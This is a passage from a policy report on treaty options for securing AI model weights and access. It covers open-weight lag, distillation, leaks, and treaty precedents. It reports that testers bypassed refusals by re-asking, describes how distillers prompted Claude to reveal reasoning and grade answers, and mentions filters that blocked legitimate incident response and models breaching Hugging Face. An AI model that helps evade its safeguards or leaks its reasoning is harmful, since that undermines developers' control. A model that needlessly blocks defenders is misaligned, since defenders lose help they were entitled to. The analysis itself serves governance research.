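Checks that reject legitimate users deny defensive tools to people who need them, as overcautious safeguards already do. According to the troubleshooting page OpenAI published for Daybreak in August, applicants who failed verification could neither try again nor appeal. OpenAI also acknowledged there that it had removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error. Anthropic does offer an appeal form. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one person wrote that Anthropic had verified them instantly as a security researcher while OpenAI kept refusing them. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but two companies that apply different private criteria are bound to disagree about some people.

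Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favor people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. A researcher at a small laboratory in Malawi, for example, may have no institutional website or well-known colleague to give as a reference. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria and free or cheap access for everyone who qualifies. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person, not an automated check, to make the decision.

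*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, criticizes tiered access more broadly. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. Each company currently sets its own tiers, and the US government steps in on grounds that outsiders cannot see. RUSI expects this to fragment access, exclude other countries, and leave companies open to capture, because each negotiates alone with a government whose favor is worth money. The paper contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Act states publicly when officials may demand access to a model.

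RUSI does not object to tiers themselves, and a treaty could meet much of its criticism by requiring published criteria and an appeal outside the company for rejected applicants. Its point about exclusion is harder to answer. When a foreign government can switch off a model overnight, cautious customers will prefer one they can download, and customer checks will no longer cover those who switch. RUSI notes that Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Member states could promise not to cut off one another's verified users without a stated reason, which would give countries without frontier companies something in return for enforcing the checks.

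RUSI also thinks that attention to closed frontier models distracts from ordinary security, such as proper logins and resistance to phishing. The NCSC found that standard practice would have stopped nearly all of this autumn's attacks, which supports that view. But AI companies would check customers while hospitals patch their own servers, and neither can do the other's job, so there is little reason to choose between the two measures.

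The shared register that Feldman and colleagues want would make exclusion much more effective and mistakes much more harmful. Every provider would ban anyone whom one provider banned, whether that was the gang or a student whom a filter wrongly flagged. If providers in the earlier example entered every flagged user, the register would hold about 1,100 innocent people for each offender. An entry should therefore require a human decision and evidence of actual misuse, and it should expire unless a provider renews it.

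## Published weights and the limit they set

After Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, a duty to secure them would have had no effect. Customer checks do not work on a published model either, because someone who has downloaded it no longer needs the provider to use it. So even if every closed model were perfectly guarded, the extortion gang could wait until an open-weight model could do the same work.

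The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Duties on closed models can delay misuse of that capability by roughly the length of this lag at most. Estimates of the lag range from about three months to about ten.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best closed and open-weight scores since January 2023 and found that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied much more in individual cases. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's score about 14 months later, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model for a time in 2024.

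In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the comparisons when Epoch randomly resamples the benchmark scores. If the open model must have the higher score on the original benchmarks, the lag grows to six months. Because the two methods differ, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

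Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Companies keep some of their best closed models unreleased, and open-weight models do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests.

Open-weight models appear to lag closed models by much longer on private tests than on public ones. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such measurements, it was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the difference may be an artifact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly.

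For the extortion gang, the lag in hacking skill matters most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came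 out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This estimate comes from an index based on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which, according to Epoch AI, test whether a model can build a working exploit. The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests because it covers only one model at one point in time.

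| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| The 17-benchmark comparison | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The 17-benchmark comparison | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
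| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

On at least one test, there is no lag at all. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. It trailed both models on a second benchmark, which requires developing exploits.

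Four to seven months seems a fair range to plan on for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, and a cautious government would plan on four. All these figures measure how long ago closed models could do what open ones can do now. AISI warned in July that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

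### What the lag is worth to defenders

Suppose a closed model that can find a new class of flaws in hospital software is released on day 0, under strict customer checks. Software makers with early access take 60 days to find and fix the flaws, and a hospital takes another 90 days to install the fixes, so it is safe from day 150. If an open-weight model matches the closed one on day 200, the hospital has been safe for 50 days, but if that happens on day 120, a criminal gang has 30 days to attack.

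These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same treaty can succeed at one hospital and fail at another, depending on how quickly each installs its updates. A hospital that never installs them gains only a delay. Project Glasswing is an example of using such a delay well.

Fixing flaws early can also help attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. In an October 29 report, Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. So a burst of repairs during the lag puts anyone who updates slowly, as hospitals often do, at greater risk.

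Attacks also become cheaper when the open model is released. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A gang that downloads a frontier open-weight model still needs hardware to run it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars in hardware to operate at full capacity. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. A new hacking capability may therefore reach criminals in two steps. After perhaps four to seven months, they can rent it from any company that hosts the open model, and by about the end of the first year they can run it on their own desktop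 computer. Between the two steps, hosting companies can still catch them by checking their customers.

This reasoning does not apply to biological weapons. Software makers can fix a flaw in weeks, but developing a new vaccine or setting up a worldwide system for screening DNA orders takes much longer. Delaying publication by a few months therefore helps little, and what matters is whether anyone ever publishes a model that could help make these weapons.

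### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Publishing a model's weights would matter less if its safeguards kept working after someone downloaded it. But AISI says that refusals barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its safeguards would hold through hundreds of steps of further training. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. Attackers with their own copy of a model can keep trying new attacks for years,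 including ones the developer did not think to test.

Removing dangerous material before training has worked better than adding safeguards afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models lost little or no ability in other subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

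This is the most promising result so far for open-weight biology safeguards, but it has two limitations. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so a terrorist who already has the right papers could get help understanding them. The models were also tiny compared with current ones such as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, and a larger model may work out more of what the filter removed.

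Filtering will probably help less with hacking. Text on how to enhance a pathogen is a small and fairly separate part of biology, but finding a security flaw is mostly a matter of reading code carefully, and programmers pay for models that do this well. Alibaba and Tencent nevertheless said recently that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). If they succeed without making the models worse at programming, a treaty could require other companies to do the same.

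### The dispute over publishing weights

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation. Axios reports that guardrails on the American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, which a filter may mistake for an attacker's request for help. GLM-5.2 answered the requests, though it was months behind the frontier.

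Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He wants the industry not to publish dangerous capabilities at all.

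Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Hugging Face, a technology company, has staff who can put a new model to work within days. The breach is still a serious argument against relying on closed models alone. Gated access for incident responders would solve part of the problem. But a company under attack may not want to send its logs to an outside provider, especially the one whose models attacked it. That company would need a model it can run itself.

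That same month, the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, and most of the AI industry objected in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Masnick's *open weights* (2026), Nvidia organized the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed it only some days after it came out. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, understands the companies to mean that holding back open models would do more damage to the wider AI industry than it would prevent.

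Anthropic did not sign, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the company also opposes a blanket ban. Masnick counters that Anthropic would still ban everything that makes such models good. Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic has never published an open-weight model and loses customers to companies that do.

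Some Americans want the United States to publish more open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable ones, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. A safer American model would give hospitals and researchers a good alternative, but criminals would keep using whichever model refused the fewest requests.

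China's reasons for publishing are partly commercial. Webster explains that open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, win attention from investors and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models, so it helps them if users run the models on their own machines. (Critics add that some of the progress is borrowed, since Anthropic has accused Kimi K3's developer of distilling Claude.)

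Webster does not think Beijing has settled its policy. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for openness in one passage and for "security and controllability" in the next. Webster is sure the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and concludes that it did not regard models like Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict releases, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize people online in China. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. The gang's use of a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital might therefore do more to persuade Beijing to limit releases than any American argument.

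In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. A Lawfare newsletter took this to mean that the agencies no longer think strong hacking capabilities can be kept from malicious users, and argued that open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. That argument goes too far, because on the figures above restricting access still gives defenders some months. But nobody can hold back a capability for long if someone else is free to publish it.

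### What a release clause could require

The mildest clause would require tests before a model's weights are published. The tests would have to cover the weights without any added safety filters, because that is what criminals will have. DeepSeek adopted this principle in a policy it published on December 3, 2026. For every model it plans to publish, the company says it will run tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four dangers covered: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

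Testers should also alter the model as a criminal would. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than the company's closed o3 model. But a test shows only what people can get out of a model with current methods. The developer cannot take the weights back if someone later finds a better method, so a model should pass by a comfortable margin.

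A test also needs a consequence, which a capability threshold would supply. DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three levels in each area of danger:

- L1 models are weaker than the best existing open-weight model, and the company may publish them after routine checks.
- L2 models equal or exceed the best open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need a further analysis of whether they come too close to certain "red lines".
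- L3 models have reached the frontier. The company may not publish their weights unless that analysis finds an adequate safety margin.

An internal committee oversees DeepSeek's policy, and the company can invite outside experts to join. 观察者网 noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from the company's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies. It is still a useful draft because it comes from a company whose business depends on publishing model weights.

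DeepSeek uses the comparison with other models to decide how closely to examine its own. A treaty should not make that comparison the rule for what may be published. If members could publish any model only slightly better than those already public, and each release scored 5% higher than the last, fifteen releases would double the score without any one of them seeming like a big step. A limit based on a list of specific dangerous abilities would not drift in this way. The list would also have to name the tests, or developers could choose a benchmark on which their model looks harmless.

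A third kind of clause would require developers to delay publishing weights. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then released them under a license that permits almost any use. Two weeks would do little for a hospital that takes 90 days to install an update, but a compulsory delay of six months, with early access for defenders, would more than double a lag of four months. The developer could keep selling hosted access during the delay and would lose less than under a ban.

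The strictest clause is a ban on publishing frontier weights. Violations would be easy to detect because inspectors can find any weights that criminals can find. But a ban would block harmless models, remove the option that Hugging Face needed, and leave countries without frontier companies dependent on foreign providers. US courts might strike it down. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

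### When a state stays outside

Let L be the lag of the best open-weight developer in the member states, D the delay that the treaty imposes on it, and M the lag of the best open-weight developer anywhere else. Criminals will use whichever model comes first, so they wait

min(L + D, M)

months after the closed model appears. A permanent ban is the case in which D has no end, and then they wait M months.

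If L is 4 months, a six-month delay makes criminals wait 10 months, unless an outsider is faster. If the best outsider is 12 months behind, a ban makes criminals wait only two months longer than the delay would, and members give up far more. If the best outsider is three years behind, the ban makes criminals wait over two years longer than the delay would.

All this depends on whether China joins, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If it stayed out, M would be about four months and no release clause could add anything for general ability. If China and the United States both joined, M would be the lag of whichever country came next. That lag is probably much longer, though nobody seems to have measured it.

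| Clause | Effect if a capable state stays outside |
|---|---|
| Tests before release | Members can still test the outsider's models after publication and warn their own defenders |
| Delayed release | Works until the outsider publishes an equally capable model |
| Capability threshold | Members hold back models whose equals the outsider gives away |
| Ban | The outsider becomes the main source of strong open-weight models |

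A stricter treaty also gives a country more reason to stay out, because every company and government that wants a model it can run itself would turn to that country. A threshold or delay should therefore lapse for a particular capability once weights that match it are public elsewhere. Otherwise, the restriction would burden members without protecting anyone. The exception should be narrower for biological weapons, because a second published model with different strengths could still help someone whom the first did not.

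Treaty members would keep some influence over how people use a model from a state outside the treaty. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one plausible chokepoint. The companies that host models are another, as long as criminals could not find a host in a state outside the treaty.

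Of the four clauses, delay best suits models that could help with hacking, because defenders can use the time and the burden on legitimate users is moderate. For models that could help a small group kill many people, members should accept a threshold above which nobody may publish the weights. This would also stop developers from escaping the weight-security duty by publishing. In both cases, the bare weights would have to be tested first so that governments know which rule applies.

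## Leaked, stolen and copied models

A release clause covers weights that a developer decides to publish. If a model is leaked, stolen or copied without the developer's approval, which duty has failed depends on how it happened.

A leak occurs when someone who lawfully holds the weights passes them on or loses control of them. A theft occurs when someone with no right to the weights copies them. Unauthorized use means running the model with a stolen key or under a false name, while the weights stay where they are. Distillation means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them.

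| Event | What gets out | Duty breached |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The weights | The holder's duty to secure them |
| Theft | The weights | The ban on stealing weights, and the custodian's security duty if its protection was too weak |
| Unauthorized use | Answers | Customer checks, if the provider skipped them, or key security |
| Distillation | Answers, and later a model with similar abilities | Customer checks, if the accounts were fraudulent; otherwise perhaps only the provider's terms of service |

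### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known leak followed a fairly cautious release in February 2023, when Meta launched a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Screening applicants does not protect the file once an approved person has it. The leak would have been much harder if researchers had used a system that let them work with the weights but not copy them.

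In March, researchers at Stanford spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. They took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with the leaked weights and a few hundred dollars could therefore make their own version.

No one has documented major harm from the LLaMA leak, probably because the models of 2023 could do little that would interest a terrorist. Meta itself later published the weights of LLaMA's successors.

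### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since a developer may never notice a theft.

The nearest case is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. On October 6 Fireworks discovered the first break-in, in which the intruders had used its internal credentials. On October 23 criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that housed its research machines, and a day later they used that provider to get into the machines. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the intruders gained access to billing records, parts of datasets and the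 incomplete model weights of a few customers.

The group was probably looking for unauthorized use of models, not for weights. 杨 describes the attack as LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. The group also ended up with some weights, though neither report suggests that they included a frontier developer's model. The case still supports a treaty that binds everyone who holds weights, because a host held these and the second break-in came through the host's own supplier.

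The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission never accessed its weights. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is much better documented than theft. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match.

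DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest and perhaps the cleverest. Its accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which lets a student model learn the method as well as the answer. They also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades to train its own model by trial and error.

Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the records behind this, so outsiders have to trust the attribution. Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In a joint warning in September, the US National Security Agency,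 the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

### The accusation over Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes him as saying only that "we have information" to this effect. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI experts called the accusation political and reckless. They objected that Kratsios had not backed it up and that nobody holds a copyright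 in a model's output.

Moonshot had issued no statement by July 24, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). But its employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days.

The joke is a weaker defense than it looks. Fable 5 was also available from June 9 to June 12, before the US order took it offline. A developer can pre-train a model on ordinary data for months, then train it on a rival's answers in the last few weeks. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but Fable could still have improved it.

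On July 27, China's government made the same point about dates. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusation had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies distill Chinese models too. The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. The answer makes no difference to the extortion gang, because Moonshot has published K3's weights, along with anything the model learned from Fable, under a license that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive.

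Neither government wants to outlaw distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) reports that the July open letter in favor of open weights also defends it. A treaty would therefore have to define the offense by how someone obtained the model's answers, for example with false identities or stolen keys. It would probably have to leave out evasion of regional bans, since China is unlikely to agree to punish its own companies for getting around a refusal to serve China.

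### What distillation carries over

A student model learns from its teacher's answers. Training on many worked programming tasks improves its programming, especially if the answers include the reasoning. The student does not receive the teacher's weights or any knowledge that the questions did not draw out. It also has to be fairly capable already, or it will copy the style of the answers without being able to produce good ones.

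The US government makes fairly modest claims about what distilled copies can do. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios wrote that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also said the copies *appear* to match the originals, at a fraction of the cost. One would expect this if the copies were trained on the tasks people test.

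Most of the teacher model's safeguards don't transfer to the student model, but its refusals limit what a distiller can collect. If Claude declines to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a student model can't learn the explanation from its answers. This protection is weaker for hacking, because a student model that has learned to read code carefully from harmless tasks will probably also be better at finding security flaws.

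Providers also hide much of a model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder, but this protection can fail too. In October, researchers at Xint described a flaw in compaction, the process OpenAI uses to shorten long conversations. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

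A duty that protects only the weights file does nothing to stop distillation. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, they would total 96 gigabytes, about a twentieth of a 2,000-gigabyte weights file. A large provider may send its customers ten times as much text in a day, so a limit on outgoing data would not catch the distiller.

Better customer checks would catch some distillation. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most, and it shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies. A treaty could make that sharing compulsory. The release clause, which requires tests before publication, matters more against criminals. A gang can use the student model only if somebody publishes it or hosts it carelessly, and the clause applies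 however the model acquired its abilities.

### Why many custodians make a leak likely

Suppose 20 custodians hold dangerous weights, and each independently has a 2% chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, in one year and about 87% over five years.

The 2% is invented, but the same formula can compare ways to reduce the risk:

| Custodians | Yearly chance of a leak at each | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
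|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 5% |
| 20, one of them careless | 0.5% at nineteen, 10% at one | 18% |

Cutting the number of custodians from 20 to 5 reduces the total risk more than halving the risk at each one. To get the total to 5% with all 20, each custodian would have to cut its risk to about one-eighth of its current level. In the last row, the nineteen careful custodians alone would have a combined risk of 9%, and the careless one doubles it. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on the custodians they trust least.

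Meta's program for researchers was an extreme case. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people and each has a 0.5% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99%.

In practice, many custodians use the same cloud companies and software, so their risks of a leak are not independent. For a given risk at each custodian, this makes a year without any leak more likely, but one break-in can also expose several models at once.

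### What can still be done after a leak

The custodian's government can warn other states. Fireworks' experience shows why the warning has to come early and why the company must keep correcting it. The company's first notice reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). It detected the second break-in on October 24 but did not publish the news about the weights until November 9, 16 days later. Under the deadlines proposed earlier, 72 hours for a first report and 15 days for a full one, the government would have had the first report by October 27 and the full one by November 8. The full report would have arrived only a day before the public announcement, so most of the benefit lies in the early report.

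Governments already send each other warnings of this kind. According to TechRadar, the US State Department told its diplomats in the spring of 2026 to raise distillation by Chinese companies with their foreign counterparts, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusations. A rival accused in a notice will deny it. States should find it easier to agree on notices of leaks, because they can report that weights have leaked without saying who took them. Such a notice won't recover the model, but it takes little effort and alerts other custodians.

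A treaty could also require hosting sites to remove leaked weights. Sites can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the code. People can also share files directly, without any site that could remove them. For a small model, removal will do little more than keep it from casual users, as with LLaMA in 2023.

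A duty to remove stolen copies works better for a very large model if it also covers companies that run models for customers, because a gang would need one of them to host the model. These companies may properly offer a published model, but they have no innocent reason to offer one they know is stolen. Covering these companies could keep the gang from using the model for some months, until a smaller model can do the same work or the gang finds a careless host abroad.

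Warnings to defenders can probably achieve the most, at least against hacking. In the earlier example, the hospital took 90 days to install the fixes and was safe from day 150. If the model leaks on day 30, the hospital is exposed for 120 days. If a warning leads it to install the fixes in 30 days instead, it is safe from day 90 and exposed for 60 days. The developer still has the model, so it can also run it against widely used software and send the flaws it finds to the makers. A treaty should require it to do so.

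A warning is much less useful for a biological capability, although companies that make DNA to order could tighten their screening within days if they had prepared.

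## Treaty models, proposals and negotiations

Governments already have ways of making each other keep dangerous things from terrorists and criminals: a Security Council resolution for weapons of mass destruction, a convention for nuclear material, mutual reviews for banking, and shared control lists for sensitive exports. A treaty on model weights and access could borrow from all four, though each would need changes to work for AI.

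### Security Council Resolution 1540

In early 2004 A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. He had used a largely private network, but existing treaties mainly restrained states. On April 28 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to close this gap.

The resolution requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use such weapons. They must also control related materials and technology, for example by accounting for them, guarding them and licensing exports.

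The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states that never agreed. The same power would be very useful for AI, because no state could opt out and publish the models that others hold back. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so both would have to agree first.

A state may also fail to comply with a duty that binds it. A committee of Council members, helped by a small group of experts, collects national reports and connects states that need help with states that offer it. The committee cannot inspect laboratories or impose fines. More than 180 states have reported at least once and many have passed new laws, but reviews found that states protected biological materials less well than nuclear ones.

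A Security Council resolution on AI could copy Resolution 1540's ban on supporting non-state actors almost word for word, and apply it to a government that gives an armed group a dangerous model. The ban on possession by non-state actors would be harder to copy. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority, which includes hospitals and AI companies such as Anthropic. Nobody has a lawful private use for a nerve-gas bomb, but private companies own nearly all frontier models, so the Council would have to specify which models it meant and who could use them. In 2004 it avoided most such detail by requiring "appropriate effective" controls and leaving each state to interpret the phrase.

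Resolution 1540 may already cover a few models. Its controls extend to technology that is on a national control list and could be used to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state listed the weights of a dangerous biology model, the resolution would arguably require the state to guard them immediately, without a new treaty.

### The nuclear protection convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect in 1987. At first, its protection duties covered only civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear facilities, but it took effect only in 2016 because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it. An eleven-year delay would be too long for changes to a treaty on AI, so its technical requirements should be in an annex that members can revise more quickly.

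The amended convention requires each party to have a protection law, a regulator and penalties, and to apply twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". One principle makes a site's operator primarily responsible for security. Another bases the requirements on the state's current assessment of the threat, which would suit AI because models keep making attackers more capable.

Protection also depends on what a thief could do with the material. Two kilograms of plutonium fall into the strictest category, while a few hundred grams fall into a lower one. A treaty could similarly require SL3 for most covered weights and SL4 for the most dangerous. Officials can weigh plutonium, but they would have to judge a model's danger by capability tests, whose results developers can dispute.

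The convention's criminal provisions are the most applicable to model weights. Parties must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, and must either prosecute or extradite a suspect found on their territory. Under the same rule for weights, if the extortion gang stole them in one member state and fled to another, the second state would have to prosecute or extradite its members. After a theft, parties must also warn the other states concerned as soon as possible.

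No international inspectors enforce the convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends advisers to countries that invite them, and the parties review the convention at conferences. The IAEA's database records more than 4,000 incidents with nuclear or other radioactive material since 1993, a few hundred of them connected with trafficking or malicious use. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but the convention is only part of the reason, because the material is also very hard to make.

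The convention does not cover material kept for military purposes. An AI treaty with the same exception would not cover the versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, though these are not a treaty. Most modern customer checks in banking come from the recommendations. A bank must identify its customer and whoever really owns the account, understand what the account is for, watch for transactions that don't fit, and report suspicions to a national financial intelligence unit without telling the customer.

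FATF and its regional partners enforce the standards by peer review. Experts from other countries grade a country's laws against each recommendation, and separately grade how well the system works in practice on eleven outcomes. An AI treaty would need both grades, because a country could pass an excellent law on customer checks while its hosting companies served customers without checking them.

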